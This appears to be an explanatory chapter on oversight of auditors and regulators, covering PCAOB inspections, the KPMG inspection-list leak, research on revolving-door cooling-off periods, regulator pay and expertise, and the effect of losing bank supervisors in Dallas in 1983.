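The Sarbanes-Oxley Act took inspections of auditors away from the profession and gave them to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC appoints the board's five members after consulting the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve. The SEC can dismiss them at will because the Supreme Court struck down their for-cause protection in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010).

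Most of the board's money comes from an annual levy on listed companies and brokers, so audit firms can't cut off funds as they did in 2000. Under the 2026 budget of $362.1 million, which the SEC (2026) approved in January, listed companies pay $280.3 million and brokers $25.7 million. Each listed company pays in proportion to its market value, so one with 1% of the total market value pays about $2.8 million. The levy protects the board from the firms it inspects but not from the SEC, which must approve the budget and the levy every year.

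The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Six firms currently receive annual inspections. The board has said that it has over 500 inspectors and that they examine 220 to 230 firms each year. Inspectors read the files of selected audits and look for what the board calls a Part I.A deficiency, in which the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it.

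The board must publish a report on each inspection of a listed-company auditor, but the act keeps much of the process secret:

| Public | Confidential |
|---|---|
| The number of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | The names of the companies whose audits had deficiencies |
| A description of each deficiency | Criticisms of the firm's quality controls, if it fixes them within a year |
| The final report | The draft report and the firm's objections to it |
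| Penalties, once a case ends | Investigations still under way |

Secrecy about investigations weakens the threat of punishment. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) reports that the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said audit firms try to "slow roll" the board's cases so that the public learns of them only years later.

An audit can be deficient even if the company's accounts were correct. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, a guide from the profession's Center for Audit Quality, notes that only one of the 312 audits the board reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement. It also warns that inspectors choose audits partly by risk, so their results may not represent a firm's work as a whole. Still, an auditor who gathered too little evidence might have missed a misstatement if there had been one. Deficiency rates therefore mainly measure discovery (d), and reveal little about whether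 auditors report what they find (r).

### The British version

Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) inspects the largest audit firms every year and publishes how many of their audits met its standards. It also writes the governance code for listed companies. Ministers appoint its chair.

After the construction company Carillion collapsed in January 2018, Sir John Kingman reviewed the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) for the government. He recommended replacing it with a regulator that had a compulsory levy and power over all directors of large companies. The FRC's levy was voluntary, and it could discipline directors only if they belonged to an accounting body. In July 2024 the government promised a draft bill to create the new regulator, but Parliament had not passed the legislation by the start of 2026, and the FRC was still supervising auditors.

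### What inspections changed

Researchers have looked for auditors who were inspected at different times, or not at all, to separate the effect of inspections from the effects of Enron and the other Sarbanes-Oxley reforms.

Many small audit firms responded to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by no longer auditing listed companies. In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, DeFond and Lennox counted more than 600 such exits among firms with fewer than 100 listed clients. The firms that left were more likely than those that stayed to have avoided peer review or broken PCAOB rules, and had worse results in their reviews and inspections. Their former clients were then more likely to receive going-concern warnings from their new auditors.

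This suggests that the prospect of inspection drove out bad auditors, but the firms left while the rest of the act was also taking effect, and a new auditor may issue more warnings simply because it doesn't know the client. Fargher, Jiang and Yu's *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation* used accruals and restatements to compare the departing firms with the small firms that took over their clients, and did not find that the departing firms had done worse audits. Restatements performed best in Rajgopal and colleagues' comparison of quality measures, so the claim that inspections improved auditing by removing bad firms is far from settled.

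Foreign auditors offer a better comparison. The board must inspect every auditor of an SEC-registered company, including auditors abroad, but some governments refused to admit its inspectors, as China's did for many years. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors in countries that admitted inspectors with auditors in countries that did not. All their clients were subject to American securities law. Auditors open to inspection did better audits. They issued more going-concern warnings, reported more weaknesses in financial controls and tolerated less manipulation of profits.

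Governments did not choose at random whether to admit inspectors, and those that admitted them may also have been tightening their own supervision. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies that used these foreign auditors but were not listed in the United States, across 55 countries. Their audits also improved after the auditor's first inspection, by more than the threat of inspection could explain. American rules for companies did not apply to them, so the improvement more likely came from a change in how the auditors worked.

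Investors seem to have noticed a difference in the United States. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, gauged investors' trust in the accounts by how far a company's share price moved in the three days around its profit announcement, relative to how much the profit differed from analysts' forecasts. The researchers used two comparisons:

- The board made limited inspections of the Big Four in 2003 and full inspections of all large firms from 2004. The researchers compared these firms' clients with foreign companies on American exchanges whose auditors did not yet face inspection.
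- The board inspected small American firms for the first time over three years. The researchers compared clients of firms it had already inspected with clients of firms still waiting.

In the first comparison, share prices reacted almost 20% more to a given surprise, so one that had previously moved a price by 5% would now move it by nearly 6%. The second comparison also showed a significant increase, which is harder to attribute to other parts of the act because few of them took effect at the same time. The increase in the first comparison was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients, where one would expect it if investors were only regaining confidence after Enron. It was also stronger among companies exempt from the new audits of financial controls.

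These results concern independence in appearance. Investors may have trusted auditors more because a regulator oversaw them, whether or not the audits had improved. Two of the three researchers had worked with the PCAOB, Gipper as a research fellow and Leuz as an adviser, although the PCAOB did not fund the study.

Lamoreaux's comparison comes closest to measuring whether the threat of inspection makes auditors do better work, and its results favour the board. None of the studies separates the effect of the board's independence from the effects of the other changes that came with it. The PCAOB also had full-time inspectors, legal powers and far more money than the peer reviewers, and a well-funded inspectorate under the profession's control might have achieved some of the same gains.

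### The leak to KPMG

An inspector can learn how a firm normally audits only if the firm doesn't know which files the inspector will read. KPMG had been getting worse inspection results than its competitors, and several times between 2015 and 2017 it found out in advance which files would be inspected.

Brian Sweet, who helped lead the board's inspections of KPMG, joined the firm as a partner in 2015 and took confidential documents with him, including a list of the KPMG audits due for inspection that year. His new colleagues asked for the list almost at once. According to prosecutors, David Middendorf, one of the firm's most senior audit partners, told him to remember where his paycheck came from. Cynthia Holder, another inspector, soon followed Sweet to KPMG and then obtained lists for 2016 and 2017 from Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the board and was hoping for a job at the firm.

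The lists were valuable because auditors at the time had 45 days after signing an opinion to finish assembling their files. In 2016 a group at KPMG used that time to recheck audits on the list and improve the paperwork before inspectors arrived. In early 2017 Sweet's group began warning partners whose audits were on the new list, and one of those partners reported it. KPMG told the board and the SEC, then dismissed five partners, including the head of its audit practice, and one other employee.

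Federal prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. In 2019, a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada, and KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over the stolen lists and widespread cheating on internal training exams. An appeals court later undermined the convictions by ruling in an unrelated case that a regulator's confidential plans are not property under the fraud laws. Criminal law may therefore do little to deter similar leaks.

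PCAOB inspectors faced no cooling-off period before joining a firm the board inspected, so they could move directly to one they had been inspecting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts moves from audit firms to the companies they audit, but its only limit on former PCAOB staff is a ban of at most a year on representing clients before the board.

A one-year wait would have made Sweet's 2015 list useless by the time he arrived. It would have been less effective against Wada, who leaked from inside the board and might have accepted a promise of a job a year later. To stop someone like him, the board would also have to restrict access to the lists and choose audits for inspection as late as possible.

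### The board since 2025

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and transferred its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed the proposal. The SEC has since used its own powers to change the board.

Erica Williams, the board's chair, left in July 2025. In January 2026 the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis chair and replaced three of the other four members (SEC, 2026). Logothetis had spent forty years at EY before retiring in 2019. The board had proposed cutting its members' pay by 20%, but the approved cuts were 52% for the chair and 42% for the others, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). The board's total budget for 2026 fell by 9.4%. In November the board approved a further cut to $350 million for 2027, which still needed the SEC's consent (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*,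 2026).

The board's work is changing too. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* describes Logothetis's plan to put less weight on inspecting individual audits and more on the systems firms use to manage quality. Reviewing systems could expose a fault that affects hundreds of audits, but a firm can have good written procedures that its partners ignore. Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. Enforcement had slowed before the new members arrived. Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counted 37 completed actions in 2025, 27% fewer than in 2024.

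In August 2026, the board published much better inspection results for the Big Four. Inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%. The two smaller firms that are inspected annually, BDO and Grant Thornton, still had rates of 34% and 33%, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026).

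CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%, and that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The post also notes that all four firms' reports carried the same date the year before, but in 2026 the dates ranged from May 21 for Deloitte and KPMG to July 22 for EY. One possible reason is that firms objected to draft findings and persuaded the board or the SEC to remove some. The post admits that this is speculation, and proposes that Congress ask whether former Big Four employees at the board and the SEC stayed out of decisions about their old firms.

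The acting chair, George Botic, had already reported that preliminary results for 2025 showed a decline before the new members were appointed, which is evidence against attributing the whole improvement to them. They could have affected how far the published rate fell, but outsiders can't compare the draft reports with the final ones. This secrecy encourages firms to cooperate with inspectors, but it also makes it hard to tell whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient.

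### Does the board cost too much?

Christina Ho, one of the members the SEC replaced, argued against the board's spending in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*. The budget grew by about 40% between 2022 and 2025, although the board had regularly spent less than it was allowed. About 27% of its enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025 were for what she called "traffic violations", such as failures to file forms, and these brought in only 6% of the penalties. She also argued that a falling deficiency rate should justify cuts if a rising one had justified hiring more staff.

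Botic defended the board in the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* as a cost-effective way to protect investors, given the size of American capital markets. Those markets are worth more than $40 trillion, so the 2026 budget comes to less than a thousandth of 1% of their value. Even a tiny improvement in how investors allocate money would therefore cover the cost, but the comparison doesn't prove that the board delivers one. The budget also leaves out the cost of the extra work auditors do because they expect an inspection, which companies pay for through audit fees.

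Ho's argument about deficiency rates is weaker than her complaint about minor cases. If the rates fell because firms feared inspection, cutting inspections could reverse the improvement. A smaller budget would reward inspectors for leniency if that was why the rates fell.

Her most serious charge is that the board is driving small firms away. She roughly estimates that the number of American audit firms registered with it has fallen by nearly 25% since 2021, compared with less than 10% for foreign firms, leaving small companies with fewer auditors to choose from. DeFond and Lennox's evidence suggests that such departures might improve audits, but Fargher and colleagues' results give less reason to think so. Both studies concern firms that left when inspections were new. The firms leaving now have been through many years of inspections, so they are less likely to be the worst auditors.

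## Limits on officials taking jobs with the firms they regulated

One of the officials who leaked the PCAOB's inspection lists to KPMG was hoping for a job there. Few officials break the law to please a future employer, but many later work in the private sector. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) traced the careers of people who headed 50 American federal agencies between 2000 and 2022, and found that 64% moved to the private sector after stepping down.

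Lawmakers usually respond with a cooling-off period, during which a person who has left a post may not take certain jobs or contact the former employer on a client's behalf. This could stop former officials from using their friendships and inside knowledge to win favours for a new employer. It could also make officials less lenient while still in office, because a job they can't take soon is less tempting. American rules mostly address the use of connections, while most of the research is about leniency in office.

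### Lenient or strict?

An official who wants an industry job can try to earn one by doing a firm favors or by showing skill. If firms reward favors, the prospect of a job is part of B, the benefit of keeping quiet, and a cooling-off period should reduce B. But if firms want people who are good at finding problems or winning difficult cases, the prospect of a job gives officials a reason to be strict, which a ban on taking such jobs would remove.

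Evidence from patents suggests that some officials favour firms in the hope of being hired by them. Examiners at the US patent office judge applications that law firms file for inventors, and some examiners later join those firms. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) reports that Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Those patents received fewer citations, which suggests that the examiners had applied a lower standard. The gap was also smaller when outside events such as a recession made hiring less likely. If examiners had simply favoured firms they admired, the job market should not have mattered.

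SEC lawyers seem to behave differently. De Chiara and Schwarz also describe a study by deHaan and colleagues (2015), who measured how aggressively SEC lawyers pursued companies accused of misrepresenting their accounts. Signs of aggressiveness included collecting higher damages and seeking criminal proceedings. More aggressive lawyers were slightly more likely to join law firms later, especially firms that specialize in SEC enforcement cases. But lawyers who later worked in Washington tended to have been laxer.

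Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) followed bank regulators' careers and found more movement between regulators and the private sector when enforcement was intense. This is evidence against the idea that banks hire mainly to reward leniency. But it doesn't show that the strictest individuals got the jobs, because banks under pressure may hire anyone who understands enforcement. Similarly, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), as cited by Duchin and Wang, found that audit firms hire former PCAOB employees in response to bad inspection reports.

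These results may be compatible. A patent examiner's future employer gains from each lenient decision. But a law firm that defends companies against the SEC loses nothing when an SEC lawyer wins a large penalty from another firm's client, and it may get more business if companies fear the SEC. Whether the hope of a job makes an official lenient could therefore depend on the employer. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) recommends that limits vary with the agency an official leaves and the role the official takes.

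### Officials who come from industry

Cooling-off periods apply to people leaving government, but officials who arrive from industry may favour their former employers. According to De Chiara and Schwarz, Barbosa and Straub (2017) studied moves in both directions in Brazilian health procurement and found that civil servants who later joined private suppliers had bought products at lower prices. When staff moved from a supplier into the administration, the administration bought more from that supplier and paid higher prices. A cooling-off period would not prevent this. Keeping new officials out of decisions about their former employers would address the problem more directly.

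Duchin and Wang give a more favourable picture of officials with industry experience. After allowing for differences between agencies and years, they found that agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year under heads who had moved between the public and private sectors. Total penalties were nearly six times as large. This correlation may not be causal, because a president who wants more enforcement may choose a different kind of person to lead an agency. The same heads also oversaw more complicated rules, which could make their expertise more valuable to firms later, so their regulatory activity may serve their careers as well as the public.

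### What the American rules restrict

The main federal rule is section 207 of title 18 of the US Code. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, describe its main restrictions:

| Who | What the former official may not do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | Contact the former agency about matters they worked on personally | Permanently |
| All employees | Contact the former agency about matters pending under their responsibility in their last year | Two years |
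| Senior employees | Contact the former agency about any matter to influence a decision | One year |
| Senior employees | Represent, aid or advise foreign entities | One year |

An employee generally counts as senior if their basic pay is at least 86.5% of a set level on the pay scale for top appointees. This threshold was $172,400 in 2021, and about 2% of federal employees were above it across the years studied.

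Apart from the provision on foreign entities, the restrictions limit whom former officials can contact, not where they can work. A senior SEC lawyer can resign and immediately join a law firm that defends companies against the SEC. For a year she can't write to SEC staff or meet with them on a client's behalf, but she can tell her colleagues what to write and say. She can also discuss SEC matters with members of Congress. A wilful violation carries up to five years in prison, but much of the help a firm would hire her for is legal.

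Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act limits auditors' moves to senior jobs with their clients. A firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked on its audit for that firm in the year before the new audit began. The executive's former colleagues might be too trusting, and the executive would know what they usually check. If the company hires an auditor into one of these posts too soon, the audit firm has to give up the client, so both have a reason to observe the wait. But the rule covers only the most senior posts, and a partner willing to wait a year can still hope for one.

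### Giving up pay to avoid the ban

Studies that compare officials by the jobs they later took share a weakness. An official who already sympathizes with an industry may be lenient in office and also attractive to its firms, without adjusting any decision to get a job. Kalmenovitz and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for signs that officials still in government valued outside jobs.

An employee whose raise takes them just over the salary threshold becomes subject to the one-year bans, and the researchers found nothing else that changes at that point. If employees didn't care about outside jobs, they would have no reason to avoid crossing it. The researchers used nearly 22 million yearly payroll records from 2004 to 2021 and counted the employees in each $1,000 band of salary. They used the bands further away to estimate how many employees there should be near the threshold, then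 looked for a surplus just below it and a matching shortage just above, after allowing for employees who cluster at the top of their pay grade.

They found this clustering in a minority of agencies, including the SEC and the FDIC in the later of two versions they released in 2023. The estimates changed considerably between the versions:

| | July 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies with significant clustering | 35 | 33 |
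| Share of their staff who respond | 31% | 49% |
| Annual pay given up to stay below the threshold | About $11,000 | About $6,400 |

The evidence that clustering exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size. In 2024, Kalmenovitz still listed the study as a working paper. The percentages are also easy to misread, because the method estimates them from people who would otherwise have earned slightly above the threshold. In the October version, only 4.3% of employees at the 33 agencies had ever earned between the threshold and $5,000 below it.

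The SEC provides the best evidence that the ban causes the clustering. From 2003 until April 2014, most of its staff were exempt from the senior restrictions, because a new pay system would have pushed many of them over the threshold. Significant clustering appeared only after the exemption ended. If a shortage of promotions had caused the clustering, it should have appeared during the exemption too.

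The employees who stayed below the threshold received nearly 30% more promotions than others with similar pay, so they were not weak performers. Their promotions slowed as they approached the threshold. Those who left government were more than twice as likely as the average departing employee to become lobbyists, but fewer than 1% did. Lobbying is more common among political appointees and others who must disclose their former government posts if they lobby. *Foot Out the Door* found that about 6.5% of such officials who left during the George W. Bush and Obama administrations became lobbyists.

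Congressional staff reacted similarly to a 2007 law that barred those earning at least 75% of a member's salary from lobbying their former employers for a year. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that staff arranged their pay to stay below the limit. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also cite Cain and Drutman (2014), who found that fewer of the staff covered by the law became lobbyists, but that demand for uncovered staff rose correspondingly.

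### Did the ban make officials stricter?

Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared SEC enforcement lawyers whose salaries were within $5,000 of the threshold. Before 2014, those above and below it had brought similar numbers of cases. Once the ban applied, the lawyers above the threshold became more active than those below it and filed more contested cases and more fraud cases. This is what one would expect if the hope of outside jobs had made them lenient.

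However, lawyers could choose whether to be above or below the pay threshold for the ban. The share just below it rose from 64% before the change to 94% afterwards. The few who remained above it presumably decided that avoiding the ban was not worth the lost pay, so they may always have cared less about private jobs and more about bringing cases. The ban could then have separated two kinds of lawyer without making either stricter.

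Comparing whole agencies provides even weaker evidence. In the October version, agencies with clustering had 15% fewer regulations than the others, and their regulations required less paperwork. In the July version, these agencies had 51% fewer regulations. Kalmenovitz and colleagues caution there that clustering was not randomly distributed across agencies, and that whatever leads staff to cluster could itself reduce regulation. The clustering near the threshold shows that officials care about outside jobs, but not that this concern causes their agencies to regulate less, and fewer rules do not necessarily mean worse oversight.

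The researchers also built a model to estimate what other policies would do. Writing in ProMarket, Kalmenovitz and colleagues report these effects from the October version:

| Change in policy | Leniency | Supply of recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the ban to two years | Falls 0.5% | Falls 0.13% |
| Abolish the ban | Rises 1.7% | Rises 0.2% |
| Double the chance of catching lenient officials | Falls 50% | Falls 4.1% |

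Drexel LeBow's April 2023 summary, *Closing the Revolving Door*, had estimated that abolishing the ban would increase leniency by almost 3%. The effects are small in every version, partly because employees can keep their pay below the threshold.

The third row suggests that raising p, the chance that someone discovers the leniency, reduces leniency far more than a longer ban does. But the 50% figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions that an official's expected penalty grows with the square of her leniency, while her reward grows roughly in proportion to it. Under those assumptions, doubling the penalty halves the leniency that suits her best, regardless of the payroll data. The researchers' preference for better detection is reasonable, but they did not measure the size of its advantage.

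### Electricity prices and elections

American states adopted laws limiting the jobs former officials could take at different times, which makes a before-and-after comparison more informative. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) used data from 1960 to 1996 to test whether electricity prices changed after states adopted these laws. State commissioners regulate these prices, and a commissioner who hopes to work for a power company might let it charge more. The laws covered large parts of state government and almost never mentioned the commissioners, so lawmakers probably weren't reacting to electricity prices when they passed them.

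Prices for homes and shops did not change significantly. Industrial prices were 5% to 9% lower in the first four years after a law took effect, but from the fifth year there was no significant difference. The laws may account for only part of this temporary difference, because industrial prices in these states were already an estimated 3% to 4% lower in the five years before adoption, although those earlier differences were not statistically significant.

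Law and Long suggest that commissioners eventually had to let power companies recover rising costs. The companies may also have found other ways to influence commissioners, such as campaign contributions. And the benefit to industrial customers may not have come from impartial regulation, because a law that stops commissioners from working for power companies can leave them free to work for factories, which want cheap electricity.

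The laws did affect careers. In a sample of 97 commissioners who left between 1994 and 2005, those whose state barred them from working on their previous cases were less likely to take private jobs. They also served about three fewer years; the average term was 6.6 years. Each extra year in office adds cases that a commissioner can't work on afterwards, so one who wants a private job has reason to leave early. The sample is small, but if the pattern is general, the law makes commissions less experienced and probably less able to discover problems (d).

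State legislators responded by staying longer. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2025), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, compared states that restricted lobbying by former officials with states that did so later or not at all. Legislators are not overseers in the sense of an auditor or bank examiner, but the study is useful because it measures who is put off by a cooling-off period. The researchers' brief for the Cato Institute gives the main results:

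- The number of new candidates fell by 0.12 per district, from an average of 0.91.
- The chance that a sitting legislator ran again rose by 3.1 percentage points, from 78%.
- The chance that a candidate had no opponent rose by 8.5 points, from 31%.

Moderate candidates were more likely to drop out than those with extreme views, who probably cared less about later earnings. Evidence on whether the laws put off better-educated candidates was mixed. A regulator might likewise lose applicants who want to work in both government and the industry, and keep those with strong feelings for or against the industry. The effect may differ in size, though, because an agency can recruit more widely or raise its pay, while an electoral district can't.

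### How long would a wait have to be?

A firm that stands to gain a lot from leniency can offer an official a higher salary to make up for a mandatory wait before taking the job. If a promised job were certain and everyone valued future money the same way, only a lifetime ban would stop officials from trading leniency for jobs. Brezis and Weiss (1997) argue in *Conscientious regulation and post-regulatory employment restrictions* that a shorter wait can work because the job may never materialize. By the time the wait ends, the firm may be bankrupt or under new managers, or the official may be ill or have a better offer.

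In the simplest version of their model, the deal stops being worthwhile when

P(T) ≤ C ÷ G

Here P(T) is the chance that the job is still available and the official still wants it after waiting T years. C is the compensation she would need to act against her conscience, and G is what the firm gains from leniency. The official discounts the firm's promise by P(T), so the firm has to promise C ÷ P(T), and it won't promise more than G.

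Suppose that leniency is worth $1 million to a firm, that an official would want $500,000 to provide it, and that the chance of the official getting the promised job falls by 10% with each year of waiting. A one-year wait would raise the promise the firm has to make from $500,000 to only about $556,000. The wait would have to last between six and seven years to halve the chance of the job and so raise the necessary promise to $1 million. These numbers are invented, but a one-year ban might have little effect on leniency for this reason, even if it applied to employment and not just to contact.

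The argument depends on the firm ignoring the cases in which it never has to pay. That makes sense if it never pays because it has gone bankrupt, but less sense if the official falls ill or takes another job, since the firm then keeps its money and can afford a larger promise. Brezis and Weiss note that a finite wait would also work if officials were more impatient than firms.

Legislators can combine a waiting period with pay high enough to keep officials in public service. The longer the wait, the less the state has to offer. Brezis and Weiss expect the balance between the two to depend on whether voters object more to taxes or to limits on people's freedom to choose their work. When they wrote, France had a five-year restriction with prison sentences for violations. Germany seemed to consider restrictions unnecessary because officials rarely left, and its constitution guarantees freedom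 of occupation. These differences fit their model, but the model assumes that each country had chosen its best policy, so almost any set of laws could fit it.

### Letting strict officials leave

A total ban would keep useful knowledge out of firms. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that several measures of a financial firm's risk fell in the quarter after it hired a former regulator, especially one from an agency that monitors such risk. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, found that companies became more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left within the previous two years, which they interpret as a benefit of knowledge. But it is hard for outsiders to distinguish knowledge of how an agency buys from influence over its buyers.

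De Chiara and Schwarz propose a ban that depends on what the official reported. In their model, each official looks for evidence that a firm's product is unsafe, and the firm can offer him a job afterwards. The firm's promise of a reward is informal, so an official needs some reason to believe it. Hiring provides that reason because future officials can see that a lenient predecessor got a good job, whereas they would not see a secret bribe. The arrangement also needs no explicit agreement, which leaves investigators little evidence to find.

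A conditional ban breaks this connection by letting officials join the firm only if they reported unfavourable evidence. Lenient officials can't take a job there, but the firm can still hire some people with useful experience. If finding unfavourable evidence takes effort, the conditional ban also gives officials a reason to look for it, so it could raise both discovery (d) and reporting (r). A blanket ban also removes the reward for leniency, but it doesn't reward officials for looking for evidence.

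The advantage of letting officials join a firm only after they have given it a bad report may be modest in practice. If only one product in ten is unsafe, honest officials will have nothing bad to report nine times out of ten, and each time the rule will bar them from joining the firm. An official who wants a job might also invent a problem. De Chiara and Schwarz therefore want the evidence to be objective and the firm to have a right of appeal. They also found that a firm might spend too little on safety because it can hire the official only after a bad report.

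A rule like this works only if decisions clearly favour or harm a particular firm. In American procurement, for example, an official who awards a contract above a certain value can't accept pay from the contractor for a time. De Chiara and Schwarz suggest something similar for patent examiners, barring them from working for law firms to which they have granted patents, perhaps only if the patents later receive few citations. A bank examiner's work is harder to classify, since one report may criticize a bank's lending and praise its managers. The rule would have to specify which finding counts, and an examiner who wanted a job could then be strict about that one and lenient about the rest.

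## Pay and expertise gaps between regulators and firms

Rotation, cooling-off periods and bans on consulting mostly address an overseer's motives. They don't help an honest regulator that lacks the staff to understand what it sees and has to ask the firm to explain. An examiner with nothing to gain or fear from a bank can still miss a problem because she doesn't understand the bank's trades.

### Why insulation isn't enough

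In Q = d × r, the quality of oversight (Q) can't exceed the chance of discovering a problem (d), because the chance of reporting it (r) is at most 1. A regulator that discovers 20% of problems and reports half of those has a Q of 0.10. Perfect insulation would raise r to 1, but Q would still be only 0.20. A regulator that discovers 60% of problems and reports half of those has a Q of 0.30.

To discover a problem, an overseer has to obtain the evidence and recognize what it means. An inspector who obtains evidence of 80% of problems but recognizes only a quarter of those discovers 20% of all problems (d = 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20). Legal rights of access help inspectors obtain evidence but not recognize what it means. For that skill, a regulator needs people who could do the work they are inspecting, and firms want to hire the same people.

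### What regulators can pay

Complaints about examiners' pay are as old as federal bank supervision in the United States. The banking law of 1863 paid examiners five dollars a day plus a travel allowance, which the first Comptroller of the Currency found too little to recruit capable people. Officials came to treat a later job in banking as part of the reward. When a senator proposed in 1934 to bar examiners from bank jobs for two years, examiner Alfred Leyburn objected that his colleagues would have nothing to look forward to.

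Federal banking agencies can now pay more than the General Schedule, the ordinary pay scale for federal office staff. They compete for examiners with banks and with one another, and their funding comes mostly from levies on banks or their own earnings, not taxes. A 1989 law, passed after hundreds of savings institutions collapsed, directed the agencies to seek comparable pay so that they would not draw staff away from one another. The SEC gained similar freedom over pay in 2002.

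Better pay should keep experienced staff longer, which raises d. It should also make dismissal more costly, which raises L in the condition p × L > B. Both effects are hard to measure because agencies often raise pay alongside other reforms, as happened with pollution auditors in the Gujarat experiment. The clearest evidence on the value of experienced staff comes from an agency that lost nearly all of them at once.

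### The district that lost its supervisors

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised thrifts, savings institutions that mostly financed homes. The bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas in September 1983. Its president had warned beforehand that supervisors' skills were "not routinely available in any job market". The bank moved in a hurry and offered meagre relocation packages, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Two field agents remained to supervise almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles.

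Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, used the move as a natural experiment. The condition of the thrifts had not prompted it. Texas had wanted the headquarters since the 1950s, and Arkansas's members of Congress had lost the influence to resist. The researchers compared federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere, which followed the same rules, between the end of 1981 and mid-1985:

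| Measure | Change in the district, relative to thrifts elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Risky property investments, as a share of assets | Up 3.5 to 5 percentage points on average |
| Total assets | Up 15% to 21% |
| Reported capital, as a share of assets | Up 0.2 to 0.4 points |
| Capital without accounting devices, as a share of assets | Down about 1 point |

By the end of 1985, the gap in risky investments had passed 7 points. Thrifts' capital averaged about 3.5% of assets at the time, so modest losses on the extra loans could wipe out that capital.

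The results barely changed after excluding thrifts in Texas, where an oil-driven property boom might have led any lender to take more risk. Thrifts in Arkansas also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, and oil mattered equally little in both states. Similar commercial banks in the district had different supervisors and showed no such change in risk-taking.

In early 1986 the other eleven districts sent 250 supervisors and examiners to the region for six weeks. Examinations more than tripled from 1985, enforcement actions rose by 76%, and staff made over 500 criminal referrals. When the visitors arrived, the thrifts' risky investments stopped growing relative to those of thrifts elsewhere. The visitors had no personal knowledge of the thrifts, so their results suggest that a general ability to read a lender's books can achieve a lot without local experience. But the oil price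 also collapsed in early 1986, so the effect of the visit is less certain than that of the departures.

Kandrac and Schlusche attribute about 24 extra failures to the loss of supervision, and estimate that these cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. This figure is rough. They used thrifts in other districts to estimate how much each kind of risk increased the odds of failure, applied that to the extra risk in the Dallas district, and multiplied the result by the average cost of a failure there. Even if the true cost was a tenth of that, generous relocation packages would have cost much less.

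The shortage also delayed the closure of troubled thrifts. Failed thrifts in the district were about three times as likely as those elsewhere to have been short of capital a year before they failed. Keeping such a thrift open gives its managers time to gamble on a recovery, usually with money the insurance fund will have to repay.

The study can't separate the effect of having fewer staff from the effect of having less skilled staff, because the district lost both numbers and skill. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), added examination to the title. Examiners checked the thrifts' books, and they also made fewer visits after the move.

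The effect of losing almost a whole department is also a poor guide to the value of one more examiner. Agarwal and colleagues compared state and federal supervisors in more normal conditions and found no relationship between the number of examiners and leniency, though shortages of skilled staff did matter. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser's *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* examines smaller differences in attention. Federal Reserve examiners spend more time on the largest banks in each of twelve districts, so a bank can get more attention because the other banks in its district are smaller. According to Kandrac and Schlusche's summary, banks that received more attention had fewer overdue loans but kept similar reserves against losses.

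### When the firm supplies the numbers

The two capital figures in the table show why a regulator can't rely on firms' reports alone. The unsupervised thrifts reported more capital than before, but the increase came from counting items such as goodwill and postponed losses, which the rules allowed. An official who relied on the reports would have concluded that the thrifts were becoming safer. Examiners at the time checked whether a thrift complied with the rules, but judging what its assets were worth was the job of the supervisors, who had left.

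Since the Basel II agreement of 2004, many large banks have used their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they must hold. One input is the estimated chance that a borrower will default within a year. A lower estimate usually reduces the capital requirement, so a bank gains if its model is too optimistic. The supervisor must approve the model, but the bank built it, owns the loan records needed to test it and employs the people who know its weak points.

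Suppose a bank estimates that 1% of its 10,000 business loans will default each year, when the true long-run rate is 1.5%. In a mild year, 100 borrowers default and the model looks accurate. To catch the error, the supervisor needs records that include a recession and someone who notices that the bank fitted the model to good years. The supervisor can miss the error without being bribed or threatened, and the bank's own modellers may believe the estimate.

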